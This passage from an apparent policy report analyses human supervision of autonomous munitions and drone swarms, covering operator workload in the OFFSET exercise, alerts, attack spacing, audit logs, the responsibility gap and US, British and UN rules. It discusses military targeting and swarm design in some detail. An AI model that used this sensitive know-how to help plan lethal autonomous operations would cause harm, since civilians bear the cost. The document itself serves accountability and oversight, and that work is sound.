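The timing of the overload matters more to a weapons commander than the average. The longest spell of overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the scenario had disabled and which drones needed new batteries. The longest of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, during network failures. Both were much longer than the 10 to 14 seconds a munition takes to dive, and in both the commander had trouble finding out the state of the swarm or making it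 respond.

Delayed data caused another problem. One commander recalled giving orders when position reports were at least half a minute old, and said, "We were flying blind." The vehicles could still carry out orders, but the commander no longer knew where they were.

### From printed tags to people

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots, and for this task the conclusion seems fair. But only two commanders took part. Both had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and relayed messages. The figure of 100 counts vehicles used during a shift, including simulated ones, so it does not mean that 100 real robots were moving at once.

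The workload figures have gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and stress probably inflated the estimates of physical effort. More importantly, the study measured how hard the commanders worked but not whether they understood the situation correctly. The crew of the Vincennes were overloaded when they misjudged their situation, but a commander can also do so when the workload is low.

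The exercise left out some things that would make lethal decisions harder. The drones' cameras could easily read the tags, and each tag had a fixed meaning. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors, or displayed its confidence in each identification, might add to the commander's work. They also report that poor images and limited bandwidth had made live video of little use in earlier outdoor exercises. Video would therefore have given a commander little help in checking whether a "hostile" was really a civilian.

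The vehicles also reacted to tags automatically, so the commander did not judge each encounter. The study supports the claim that one trained person can direct a large group towards buildings and areas, but it provides almost no evidence that the same person could approve a hundred attacks or notice one that should not happen. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, when discussing delivery drones, that the work was a first step and not "a final solution".

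### Orders to groups and alerts by exception

OFFSET's commanders coped partly because they gave orders to groups. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research, describes a study of simulated foraging in which operators used group methods to control a swarm. Their workload hardly changed with the swarm's size. If one order directs a whole group, adding 20 machines need not add 20 interactions.

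In exchange, the commander no longer knows which machine will do what. If one munition in the valley carries an outdated signal library, an order to "search the northern half" may send it to the area where the library's errors matter most. The software that assigns the munitions could exclude it, but only if somebody has entered the library's version number.

The OFFSET commanders lost much of the benefit of letting the software choose vehicles whenever they could not trust its choice. In some shifts, it assigned real and simulated vehicles to the same order. One commander then had to pick out simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. He described this work as tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for anything else. Commanders of armed drones would face the same problem if they had to keep particular drones away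 from a school.

A swarm may also need time to settle after an order. If the operator sends a second order while the drones are still moving into position, the swarm may split. The display should therefore show the last order and whether the swarm has finished responding to it.

With alerts by exception, the operator leaves the machines alone until one reports a problem. This takes less attention, but it reveals only problems that the designers expected and the sensors can detect, and automation bias makes it easy to assume that no alert means no problem. Cummings and Mitchell found that even in a highly automated system of this kind, slow recognition of problems cut the number of drones an operator could handle by 36%.

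False alerts limit the method further. If each of 100 munitions raises one false alert every ten minutes, the operator receives ten a minute and can check only six. Designers could halve the alerts by raising the threshold, but this would also remove some real ones. It might be better to rank alerts by how soon an attack will begin and how close it is to civilians or friendly troops.

### Sharing supervision and spacing out attacks

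A force can also divide the machines among several operators. In the queueing example, giving two operators five machines each instead of giving one operator all ten cuts the average wait from 20 seconds to about five. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators with an experiment and a simulation, and found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. Spare time lets them respond when several machines need help at once.

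The disadvantage of dividing the group between commanders is that nobody follows all of it. On the last day of the OFFSET exercise, two commanders divided the Raytheon team's part of the town into east and west. One said this lowered his workload, while the other said it raised his, partly because he had to work out whether events near the boundary came from his own orders or his colleague's. Neither could see an order until the other had issued it, and the log did not record which commander had given each order.

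For weapons, splitting the work by task might be safer than splitting it by area. One operator could watch the whole group's position and fuel while a second checked planned attacks near roads and friendly units. But the second operator might not know that the helicopters were late, so somebody would still have to combine what the two operators knew.

The force can instead limit how many munitions attack at once. If the operator can check two attacks in 25 seconds, the software could let no more than two munitions begin their dives in any 25-second period. This comes closest to preserving the control that a person has over one weapon. However, a hundred attacks would then take about 21 minutes. The operator would see each dive, but the information about targets still in the queue would become increasingly out of date unless the munitions checked them again before attacking.

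This method does not work for some weapons. The 40 skeets from a CBU-105 strike within seconds, so spacing out their strikes would defeat their purpose. The same problem arises when an air-defence system faces a mass attack. A commander who cannot accept the delay has to rely on limits set before launch.

### When acceptable behaviours produce an unwanted result

A group of machines can do something nobody wanted even when each machine follows a sensible rule. In a harmless example from the OFFSET swarm, each vehicle planned its own route out of the launch area, but when many left together, they blocked one another. The commander sometimes had to order drones to rise a little so they could find a clear path.

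The Russian V2U attack drone, described in The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, could have a similar problem. Wings of different colours show the drones their order of attack, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move ahead of its turn and take the drones behind it along. A patch of smoke could therefore rearrange the whole attack, even though following the drone ahead is a reasonable rule for each drone.

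Sharing information can turn one mistake into many. Suppose ten munitions each identify a target on their own, with a 5% chance of error, and the errors are unrelated. On average, half a munition per mission attacks the wrong thing, and all ten almost never do. If one munition instead makes the identification and the other nine accept it, the average is the same, but all ten attack the wrong thing in one mission out of 20. A commander who compared only the averages would see no difference between the two designs.

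Several attacks can together cause too much harm even if every target is correctly identified. For example, four enemy radars might stand beside the only road out of the valley. Destroying any one of them might leave enough of the road open for refugees, but destroying all four could close it, even if each munition attacked a permitted target within its area and time limit. The commander needs a limit that covers the whole group, such as no more than one attack within 100 metres of the road, and the munitions need a way to apply it jointly.

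Testing one munition cannot reveal effects that arise when several operate together. Four munitions form six pairs that could interfere with each other, and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Testers can simulate many combinations, but they should include lost links and damaged drones, because a rule that spaces out attacks may work only while the munitions can communicate. An alert system that monitors each munition separately will also miss these effects, because no single munition is behaving abnormally.

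### Drone swarms in 2026

In accounts of actual strikes, armed swarms under one operator were still small by 2026. The Ukrainian company Swarmer had its first reported success with one scout drone and two bombers, according to The Straits Times. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then engage it automatically. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but that is not evidence that one person can control the attacks of so many in combat.

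Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, mainly saves the operator piloting work. Its drones fly to an area and circle there until the operator, who chooses the targets, tells them to strike. A Ukrainian soldier who uses it told the newspaper that it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults.

Companies have also staged live-fire demonstrations. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* reports that one operator used Auterion's software to direct three drones, which destroyed three different targets at a range in Florida. Swarm Aero (2026) claims that a single operator used its software to control seven kinds of platform at a US Navy experiment, and that all three live shots hit. A system that hit only half the time would still hit with all three shots in one series out of eight, on average. The company's announcement also omits how often the operator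 had to intervene, which a buyer would need to know to estimate fan-out.

Russia's state defence company, Rostec, claims to have tested a larger group of ten loitering munitions under one operator, according to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*. One munition finds a target and sends its coordinates to the rest, and the whole group attacks after the operator confirms the target. The operator's workload is low because there is only one decision to make, but one mistaken confirmation would release all ten munitions. Describing this as one person supervising ten weapons overstates how much supervision each weapon gets.

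Government trials have been more modest. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reports that the army completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones intended for tasks such as reconnaissance. Thales has begun flight trials of a system for one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced software that would let one person control a mixed group of uncrewed systems, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. None of these reports has evidence on how well an operator would notice a wrong attack.

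### Uncrewed aircraft directed by pilots

Air forces are also developing uncrewed jets that take orders from the pilot of a nearby fighter. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025. That December, Boeing reported that its uncrewed MQ-28 had destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile while working with a crewed fighter and a crewed radar aircraft. The test showed that the MQ-28 could carry out an attack as part of a team, but not how many such aircraft one pilot could direct in a fight.

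The fan-out formula assumes that supervision is the operator's only job, but a pilot also has to fly. With 90 seconds of neglect time and 10 seconds per interaction, each uncrewed aircraft takes up a tenth of the pilot's attention. A pilot who can spare 30% could direct three instead of ten, even if no aircraft ever had to wait for the pilot. If a missile approaches the fighter, the pilot may have no attention to spare just when the uncrewed aircraft are most likely to need a decision.

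A fighter pilot flying near the uncrewed aircraft has some advantages over an operator at a distant ground station. The shorter link can be harder to jam, and the fighter's radar may provide an independent check on the data the uncrewed aircraft send. But a pilot who is flying and fighting has little time to make that check. The commander could decide before take-off that the radar aircraft's crew will take over supervision when the fighter comes under attack, and that the uncrewed aircraft will start no new engagements until that crew confirms it has control.

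## Records of the operation and responsibility for it

Suppose that 41 minutes after launch, one of the four munitions dives on the weather radar at the valley's airfield and kills two technicians. The operator thinks the munition malfunctioned, while the manufacturer thinks the operator loaded the wrong list of signals. The munition is in pieces, so investigators have to rely largely on the audit log, a record of data, settings, commands and events that lets them reconstruct a decision.

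### What a log must contain

One of the 13 groups in the CNA list covers logs made during an operation. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the system records every command it receives, each loss of signal, the version of every algorithm in use, and the identification and confidence level of each object it senses. They also want timestamps throughout and the names of the accountable operator and commander. For the weather radar, the most useful records would be these:

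| Record | What investigators could learn from it | Where a copy could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits loaded before launch, and later changes | Whether the airfield was inside the permitted area | Ground station |
| Versions of the software and signal library | Whether the munition carried the version that passed its tests | Ground station |
| Signal received, type matched and confidence | Whether the weather radar resembled a listed type | Munition, or ground station if the link worked |
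| Commands sent and commands received | Whether an abort order arrived, and when | Ground station for those sent, munition for those received |
| Link status | Whether anyone could have intervened | Both |
| What the operator's screen showed | Whether a warning was visible | Ground station |
| Who authorised the launch and each change | Whose decision to examine | Headquarters |

The clocks on the munition and the ground station must be synchronized. In the earlier time budget, the abort order arrived about half a second too late for the munition to steer clear. If the two clocks differed by one second, investigators could wrongly conclude that the order had arrived in time and that the munition had failed to respond.

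None of CNA's questions about data fields is about what the operator's screen showed. This is a serious omission. If the ground station received a warning but displayed it behind another window, a log of everything the munition sent would make the operator look careless.

Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether investigators can trace each decision to the sensor data, commands, algorithms and training data behind it, and to the mission orders it was meant to serve. They ask whether non-technical people can understand the data, and whether the force keeps logs until the time limit for prosecuting any possible crime has passed. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets no time limit for war crimes, so a force that kept logs that long would never delete the log of an attack that may have been a war crime.

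Another question is whether outsiders can inspect the logs. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state could hold all the evidence international law requires without disclosing any of it at home.

### Records lost with the weapon

A munition destroys its own log when it hits its target, but if it has a working link, it can send part of the log before it dives.

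How much the munition can send depends on the link. Suppose the receiver produces 40 megabytes of raw signal data a second and the link carries 100 kilobits a second. Sending the last two seconds of raw data would take about 107 minutes. A 20-kilobyte description of the radar pulses would take 1.6 seconds, and a 200-byte summary with the matched type, confidence and position would take almost no time. The summary would show that the munition had mistaken the weather radar for a military one, but only the pulse description could help explain why.

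If an enemy jams the link, even the summary is lost. The surviving records may then understate the error rate, because attacks without a link may go wrong more often. Suppose 80 munitions attack with a working link and two hit the wrong thing, while 20 attack without one and four hit the wrong thing. The error rate in the logs would be 2.5%, but the true rate would be 6%. Staff should therefore count the missing logs and use drone video, intercepted messages or a visit to the site to try to find out what those munitions hit.

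A recorder that could survive the munition's impact would add weight and cost, and the enemy might find it first. Encryption would make its data harder for them to read. Munitions that return without attacking are a cheaper source of data, and their logs may include civilian radars that nearly matched a target.

### What a log cannot show

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that an AI system can keep a more objective record than people can of the information it considered and the options it rejected. The paper says this audit trail provides the evidence needed to hold commanders to account and does not absolve them.

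Such records are only part of the evidence. Investigators could tell from the USS Vincennes's recordings that the airliner was climbing, but not why a petty officer called out that it was descending. Similarly, the munition's log might show that the operator acknowledged a warning about the weather radar at 10:41:07, but it would not show whether the operator had read it.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises a well-known account of meaningful human control, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, as requiring that outcomes be traceable to a human who understood what the system could do. A log can show who authorised an attack, but it may not show whether that person understood the weapon.

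Before launch, a commander could provide some of the missing evidence by recording a short statement of what the munitions might mistake for a target, how many matches to expect and what would justify stopping. Investigators could compare the statement with what the commander had been told. They should also interview the crew before showing them the recordings, because people may adjust their memories to fit a recording they have seen.

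### Correcting the commander's picture before the next launch

Within the control structure, the log's main use is to correct the commander's process model. Suppose the munitions wrongly matched 1% of civilian transmitters in testing, but on the first mission they wrongly match three of the 40 they detect. If the 1% rate held in this valley, three or more wrong matches would occur in fewer than one in 100 such missions. The commander should stop relying on that rate there and either remove the confusing signal type from the list or keep the munitions away from those transmitters.

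The log alone could not reveal this problem, because it would list all three transmitters as military radars. Someone has to compare the matches with other intelligence. The log also omits anything the receiver failed to detect, so it contains little information about missed targets.

Stumborg and colleagues list further uses for the records, including training operators, developing new tactics and providing data for later versions of the software. Some of these take months. A one-page comparison of expected and actual matches is more useful than a complete archive to a commander who plans to launch again the next day.

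### Investigating an unintended attack

The seventh principle in Robert Work's CNAS paper requires commanders to take appropriate action if they obtain evidence that a weapon may be operating contrary to expected performance, the law, policy or the rules of engagement. It also requires any investigation of an unintended engagement against noncombatants to determine what caused it. Work lists several possible causes: faulty design, inadequate testing of failure modes, operator error or improper use, poor training, faulty intelligence, misidentification, malfunction, and enemy action such as hacking or spoofing.

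The word "may" is valuable because it means a commander cannot wait for proof. Three wrong matches should prompt action even if nobody was hurt. But the duty to investigate is too narrow. It covers the two technicians but not the crew of a friendly radar, because the crew are combatants, even though the same fault could kill either group.

The causes Work lists can also occur together. In this case, the munition misidentified the radar, testers had never tried it against one, and nobody compared the test conditions with the valley. An investigation that stopped at "misidentification" would lead to a software fix and leave the other two problems unsolved. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown was more useful because it looked for more than one cause.

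If the software was frozen and the pulse data survived, investigators can replay the attack. They feed the recorded data into the same version with the same settings and check that it produces the same match. Then they change one feature at a time, such as the interval between pulses, until the match disappears. This can reveal which feature caused the mistaken match, even if nobody can explain the software as a whole. Replay does not work for a weapon that kept changing its own software and left no copy of the version that attacked.

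### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that even a perfect investigation might find nobody to blame. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whether a court should try the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. Applied to the weather radar, the argument runs as follows:

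1. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew it would happen and controlled whether it did.
2. The commander did not know that the munition would attack the weather radar.
3. The commander did not control whether it did.
4. Nobody else meets both conditions, and blaming a machine makes no sense.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, and that without this we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.

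**Knowledge and control as conditions of blame.** The first premise is too strict. Someone who fires a rifle through a closed door may not know that anyone is behind it, but is still to blame for taking the risk. The commander knew that the airfield had a weather radar and that nobody had tested the munitions against one. Knowingly accepting an unmeasured risk can itself be blameworthy, and it would have been here even if the munition had hit nothing.

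Accepting an unmeasured risk isn't always blameworthy, since commanders do it all the time. Much depends on whether they could reasonably have measured or avoided the risk. Excluding the airfield from the search area would have taken minutes. If an enemy radar had been operating beside the airfield and the helicopters had been carrying wounded soldiers, the same decision might have been defensible.

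A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that the commander is to blame for the gamble but not for the deaths, since another commander might take the same gamble and be lucky. But drunk drivers can be lucky too, and few people conclude that nobody is responsible for those they kill.

A commander is to blame for an autonomous weapon's error only if they could have foreseen that kind of error. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates such a weapon can at least foresee that it may make errors, but this general knowledge is not enough. Every driver knows that brakes can fail, yet we don't blame a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning. In this case, the gap in the test report made the error foreseeable, and an earlier log showing a near match with a weather radar would have made it more so.

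Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. *The Start Button Problem* similarly points to the choice to activate the weapon. A more demanding test is whether the commander could have prevented this attack by setting a different limit, and moving the boundary would have prevented it. If a hidden fault had stopped the boundary from working, only cancelling the mission would have prevented the attack, and the third premise would be much stronger.

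Sparrow's argument is about more advanced machines, whose actions are influenced but not determined by the orders they receive. He accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be similar enough to long-range artillery that the officer who orders its use remains responsible. The munitions compare signals with a list, so they are comparable to artillery in this respect. He objects that assigning responsibility this way treats "smart" weapons as no different from "dumb" ones. But even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than artillery, its commander can still be responsible for the risk of the remaining mistakes.

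Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) adds the manufacturer to those who might end up in court. Sparrow argues that the makers are to blame if they hid a limitation, but that responsibility passes to those who use the weapon anyway if the makers disclosed it. Blame is harder to assign when several people each made a small, understandable mistake. To address this, CNA proposes requiring, for every component and every moment of an operation, a human who understands the component and is legally accountable for authorising its use. Someone would then always be accountable, but that person might have had little power to prevent the attack, an outcome Sparrow also considers unfair.

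Even if a commander studies good tests and sets tight limits, a weapon might kill two civilians because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in any war, and he objects only to weapons that make them typical. They should be rare for a tested munition with frozen software in a well-studied valley, but could be normal for a weapon that rewrites its own targeting software in flight. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" addresses the remaining gaps in responsibility by making the state responsible instead of an individual.

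### Why command responsibility does not easily cover machines

A person can deserve blame without having committed a crime. A commander who deliberately uses a munition to kill civilians is a war criminal. But Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, note that the ICC's rules on intent do not include recklessness. A commander who took a reckless risk with the weather radar might therefore escape direct liability.

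Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes. Courts developed the doctrine for people in charge of other people, and the elements in article 28 of the Rome Statute reflect this.

| Element | With a soldier | With a munition |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control over a subordinate | Orders, discipline, removal from duty | Settings, and a link that may fail |
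| A crime by the subordinate | The soldier usually has to act with intent or knowledge | The munition makes a wrong match |
| The commander knew or should have known | Complaints, reports, earlier incidents | Test reports and logs, or no warning at all |
| The commander failed to prevent, repress or report it | Stop the soldier or refer the case for prosecution | Correct or withdraw the weapon |

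Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the doctrine of command responsibility can still apply to autonomous cyber weapons. In their view, such a weapon is a subordinate because it works within a system of command and control. It can commit the wrongful act that makes up a crime even though it is not a moral agent. They compare it to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may have an excuse, but the commander still had a duty to prevent the killing. For a weapon, the commander's duty to repress crimes becomes a duty to fix the software or take the weapon out of service.

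Under this reading, a commander could have to answer for a war crime when a munition misidentifies a civilian building as a military one, even though a soldier's honest mistake of the same kind is normally not a war crime. There may be good reasons to hold commanders to a stricter standard for machines, but a treaty should probably state that standard openly.

The elements on control and knowledge also create bad incentives, because poor communication links and poor logs could protect a commander. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that is out of contact, and that a court cannot infer actual knowledge from incomplete or unintelligible reports. They answer that "should have known" requires commanders to seek information, learn the weapon's limitations and question its reports. A reasonable commander would not use a weapon without being able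 to control it or predict its behaviour. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* doubts that this is enough, because a weapon acting at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. That objection is strong for a first failure but weak for the weather radar, because the test report had already warned of the problem.

### Miller's model of human control

Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), uses the doctrine in a different way. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Designers must make it possible for commanders to do three things:

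- understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to their forces,
- limit at least when and where it operates, and
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

These correspond to prior knowledge, operating limits and records. The circumstances determine whether the commander also needs feedback and a means of intervening. Miller imagines a tank-hunting weapon with a slightly higher rate of false positives than a human. On a road far from any town, limits on time and area may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander may also need to mark places the weapon must not attack. If it can't reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person has to supervise it, and the commander must be able to make it stop attacking if the link fails.

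As a design standard, this avoids the dispute about whether a machine can be a subordinate or commit a crime. It also makes investigation part of control rather than something that happens afterwards. Miller thinks investigators will need AI whose reasoning people can review. Without it, commanders could only restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Replaying recorded data would sometimes give them a third option, if the data survived.

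His answer to the responsibility gap is less secure. He accepts that a commander is not liable for an unforeseeable error, but argues that an error can be unforeseeable only the first time. After that, a commander who fails to investigate and keeps using the weapon may be criminally liable. This argument works only if units share their logs. Otherwise, ten units with the same munition could each have their own "first" failure.

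It also depends on what counts as the same failure. Suppose the force removes the weather radar's signal from the library after the attack on that radar, and a munition then attacks an air-traffic radar. A commander could call this a new and unforeseeable error, while a prosecutor could call it a second attack on a civilian transmitter. Miller does not settle how broadly to describe a failure, so a force would have to decide. It could, for example, treat any match with a civilian transmitter as the same failure and suspend launches near all such transmitters until investigators found the cause.

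## What governments require of a commander's control

If the four munitions were American, the U.S. Department of Defense directive would require approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development began, and from three again before any unit received them. Senator Mark Kelly wants to add to these requirements with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A third text is the report that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted by consensus in September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

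The table compares the three texts by the five functions. Its last column follows the summary that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave a week later. The summary comes from a United Nations machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Function | US directive (2023) | Kelly's bill (2026) | UN expert group's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Realistic tests, legal review, training on the weapon's limitations | Training, tests by a red team, certification | People can understand the weapon's use and likely effects |
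| Operating limits | Time, area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions | None named, apart from the law and rules of engagement | A general requirement of control and human judgement |
| Feedback | The weapon's status | The weapon's status and the logic of its decisions | The same general requirement |
| Intervention | Clear on and off procedures, and a means of halting operator-supervised weapons | Means to intervene "when appropriate given system design" | The same general requirement |
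| Records | Auditable technology and data collection, but no express duty to log each attack | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions, plus a store of incidents | Measures on responsibility and accountability |

The directive currently binds American forces. The bill will have no legal force unless Congress enacts it, and the expert group's report leaves open whether its contents will become law.

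### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive's glossary doesn't define that phrase, although it defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state". Readers have to infer its meaning from what officials must check before a weapon enters service. Officials must verify that the weapon's makers and users have demonstrated that its capabilities, interface, doctrine and training allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment.

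The directive requires someone to produce evidence that the weapon allows a commander to exercise human judgement. A weapon can meet this requirement even if the commander approves a launch without reading the test report. The directive covers the commander's own conduct more briefly, requiring "appropriate care" and obedience to the law, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive requires the display to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a display could have warned the operator on the USS Vincennes that his equipment would not follow the airliner by itself. The directive also counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a failure of the weapon system, so a manufacturer cannot treat a confusing display as the crew's responsibility.

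The display must also give "transparent feedback on system status", but the commander of the munitions needs information about their surroundings too. A screen could show each munition's position, mode and fuel accurately without showing that a friendly radar unit has driven into the valley.

The training requirements have a similar gap. The armed services must regularly review training so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy action, but they have to certify only operators as trained. The commander who decided not to exclude the airfield from the search area would not need a certificate, despite being legally responsible for that decision.

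The directive is stricter about testing. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, and before fielding they must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor whether the weapon's surroundings, its data or the way forces use it have changed enough to cause failures.

The directive requires combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations, to use each weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing. Read strictly, this would rule out sending munitions tested over open desert into a valley with a weather radar. The rule helps only if someone compares the two places before launch, and the directive does not assign anyone in the field to do so.

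### Which weapons need senior approval

Many autonomous weapons are exempt from the double review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects and not people. Phalanx guns and the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot seem to qualify, but weapons that go out and search for targets, such as the four munitions or LOCAAS, do not.

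There are good reasons to treat defence differently, since the crew is usually close by, the defended area is small, and incoming missiles leave little time to respond. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were also defending against missiles. An exemption based on a weapon's intended targets does not address the risk that it may mistake something else for one. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards on testing, training and interfaces, but three officials do not have to check them beforehand.

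A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Adding a radar to the munitions' signal library changes the targets, but it is unclear whether one more signal is a substantial difference. Weekly updates could make a weapon very different from the approved version, even if each change looked small.

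The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive sets no expiration date for such a waiver and does not require anyone to tell the commander about it.

One provision applies directly to commanders, who need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon so that it operates outside its exemption. If a drone is exempt because its operator chooses every target, a commander needs that approval before ordering the crew to let the software choose.

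### The revision ordered in June 2026

No revised directive was public by early October, a month after the White House's 90-day deadline. Debate about the revision has mostly concerned which weapons it should cover. For a commander, three smaller changes might matter more: certification for commanders as well as operators, a log of each attack if the weapon can provide one, and feedback about the weapon's surroundings.

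The existing directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, such as an AI tool that sorts intelligence reports and proposes targets. Under this directive, such a tool might never face the tests that a munition must pass, even if it supplies the munition's targets. The targeting doctrine that the American military revised in April 2026 does cover these tools, but it mainly warns staff not to rely on them too much.

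Meanwhile, pressure to field more autonomous weapons is growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command over uncrewed forces to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

### Senator Kelly's bill

Kelly's bill would require "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the context in which a weapon operates, supervise the weapon, end its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. Unlike the directive, the bill applies to any AI capability that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, so software that proposes targets would have to give its operators enough information to understand and oversee it.

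The bill is strongest on records. It would require data on how a weapon selected its targets and what its operators did, so that reviewers could judge whether people had remained responsible. It would also set up a central incident database, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that would include cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but people did not let the attack go ahead.

If units shared records of incidents, one unit could learn before launch that another's munition had nearly identified a civilian weather radar as a target, then returned without attacking. This would fix a weakness in Matthew Miller's account of command responsibility, in which ten units could each have their own "first" failure with the same munition.

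The provisions on intervention are much weaker. The bill would require that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, and take manual control if an enemy jams it, but each requirement applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could leave out the data link to save money and then argue that intervention is not appropriate for a weapon without one.

If a rule is meant to shape how weapons are designed, manufacturers should not be able to avoid it through their design choices. The drafters presumably didn't want to require the impossible, since nobody can take manual control of a munition whose link is jammed. But it would be better to require the manufacturer to explain why a weapon has no link and what tighter limits make up for it.

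The bill would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision before the Pentagon could field it. During the tests, a red team would try to jam and spoof the weapon, and testers would have to repeat the tests after any significant change to the software or surroundings. The bill contains no waiver like the one in the directive. In a war, the certification requirement could delay a useful weapon, and it would give manufacturers a reason to describe their weapons as supervised even if the supervisor had only seconds to act.

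The bill would also require operators to practise identifying targets without automated help and to take regular tests in it. An operator who has never classified a radar signal unaided has little basis for rejecting the machine's classification.

### British, French and Russian standards

Britain calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy allows this to be either real-time supervision or limits on how the weapon operates. A commander could therefore comply by monitoring the weapon over a live video link with a means of aborting, or by restricting it to a small area and a short time, without a link.

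That range is sensible, since it would cover both a Phalanx gun and a mine in deep water. However, "involvement" is a weak word, because it includes watching an attack on a screen without being able to do anything about it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, supplies some of the missing detail. It covers AI throughout British defence and deals mainly with how teams develop, test and manage it and who is responsible for its risks. It therefore adds most to what a commander knows about a weapon beforehand. A commander could not use it to decide whether 60 minutes is too long for a weapon to operate in a particular valley.

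France bans what it calls lethal autonomous weapons systems but permits "partially autonomous" ones. In *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report carried by Gulf News, Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry's AI agency said a commander always exercises "appropriate control". The scope of that control varies with how critical the system is and the operational context.

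Russia's position leaves states the most freedom. Russia told the United Nations meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Under this position, a Russian commander could use any form of control that the Russian government approved.

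### What the UN expert group agreed

The group's report requires control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law of war, and it includes measures for exercising both. The report classifies a weapon by what the weapon can do, as the chair explained on the session's last day, according to a UN transcript. But the American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends them to function. A drone whose software could choose targets alone, but whose operator confirms each one, might therefore fall under the group's report and still be exempt from the American senior review.

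States already disagree about what the requirement means. Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that its references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also denied that the report obliges states to share source code or training data.

The order of the words may matter too. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control". In September the chair and Türkiye both put "control" first, so "human" describes only the judgement. This may be an accident of drafting, but a state could argue that the new wording lets software exercise the control as long as a person exercised judgement before launch. Türkiye's statement is already close to that position.

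### What the final text leaves out

According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and other states weakened the report in the final session. The group says the report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report also refers only to the law of war, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. That excludes human rights law, which would govern police use of such weapons.

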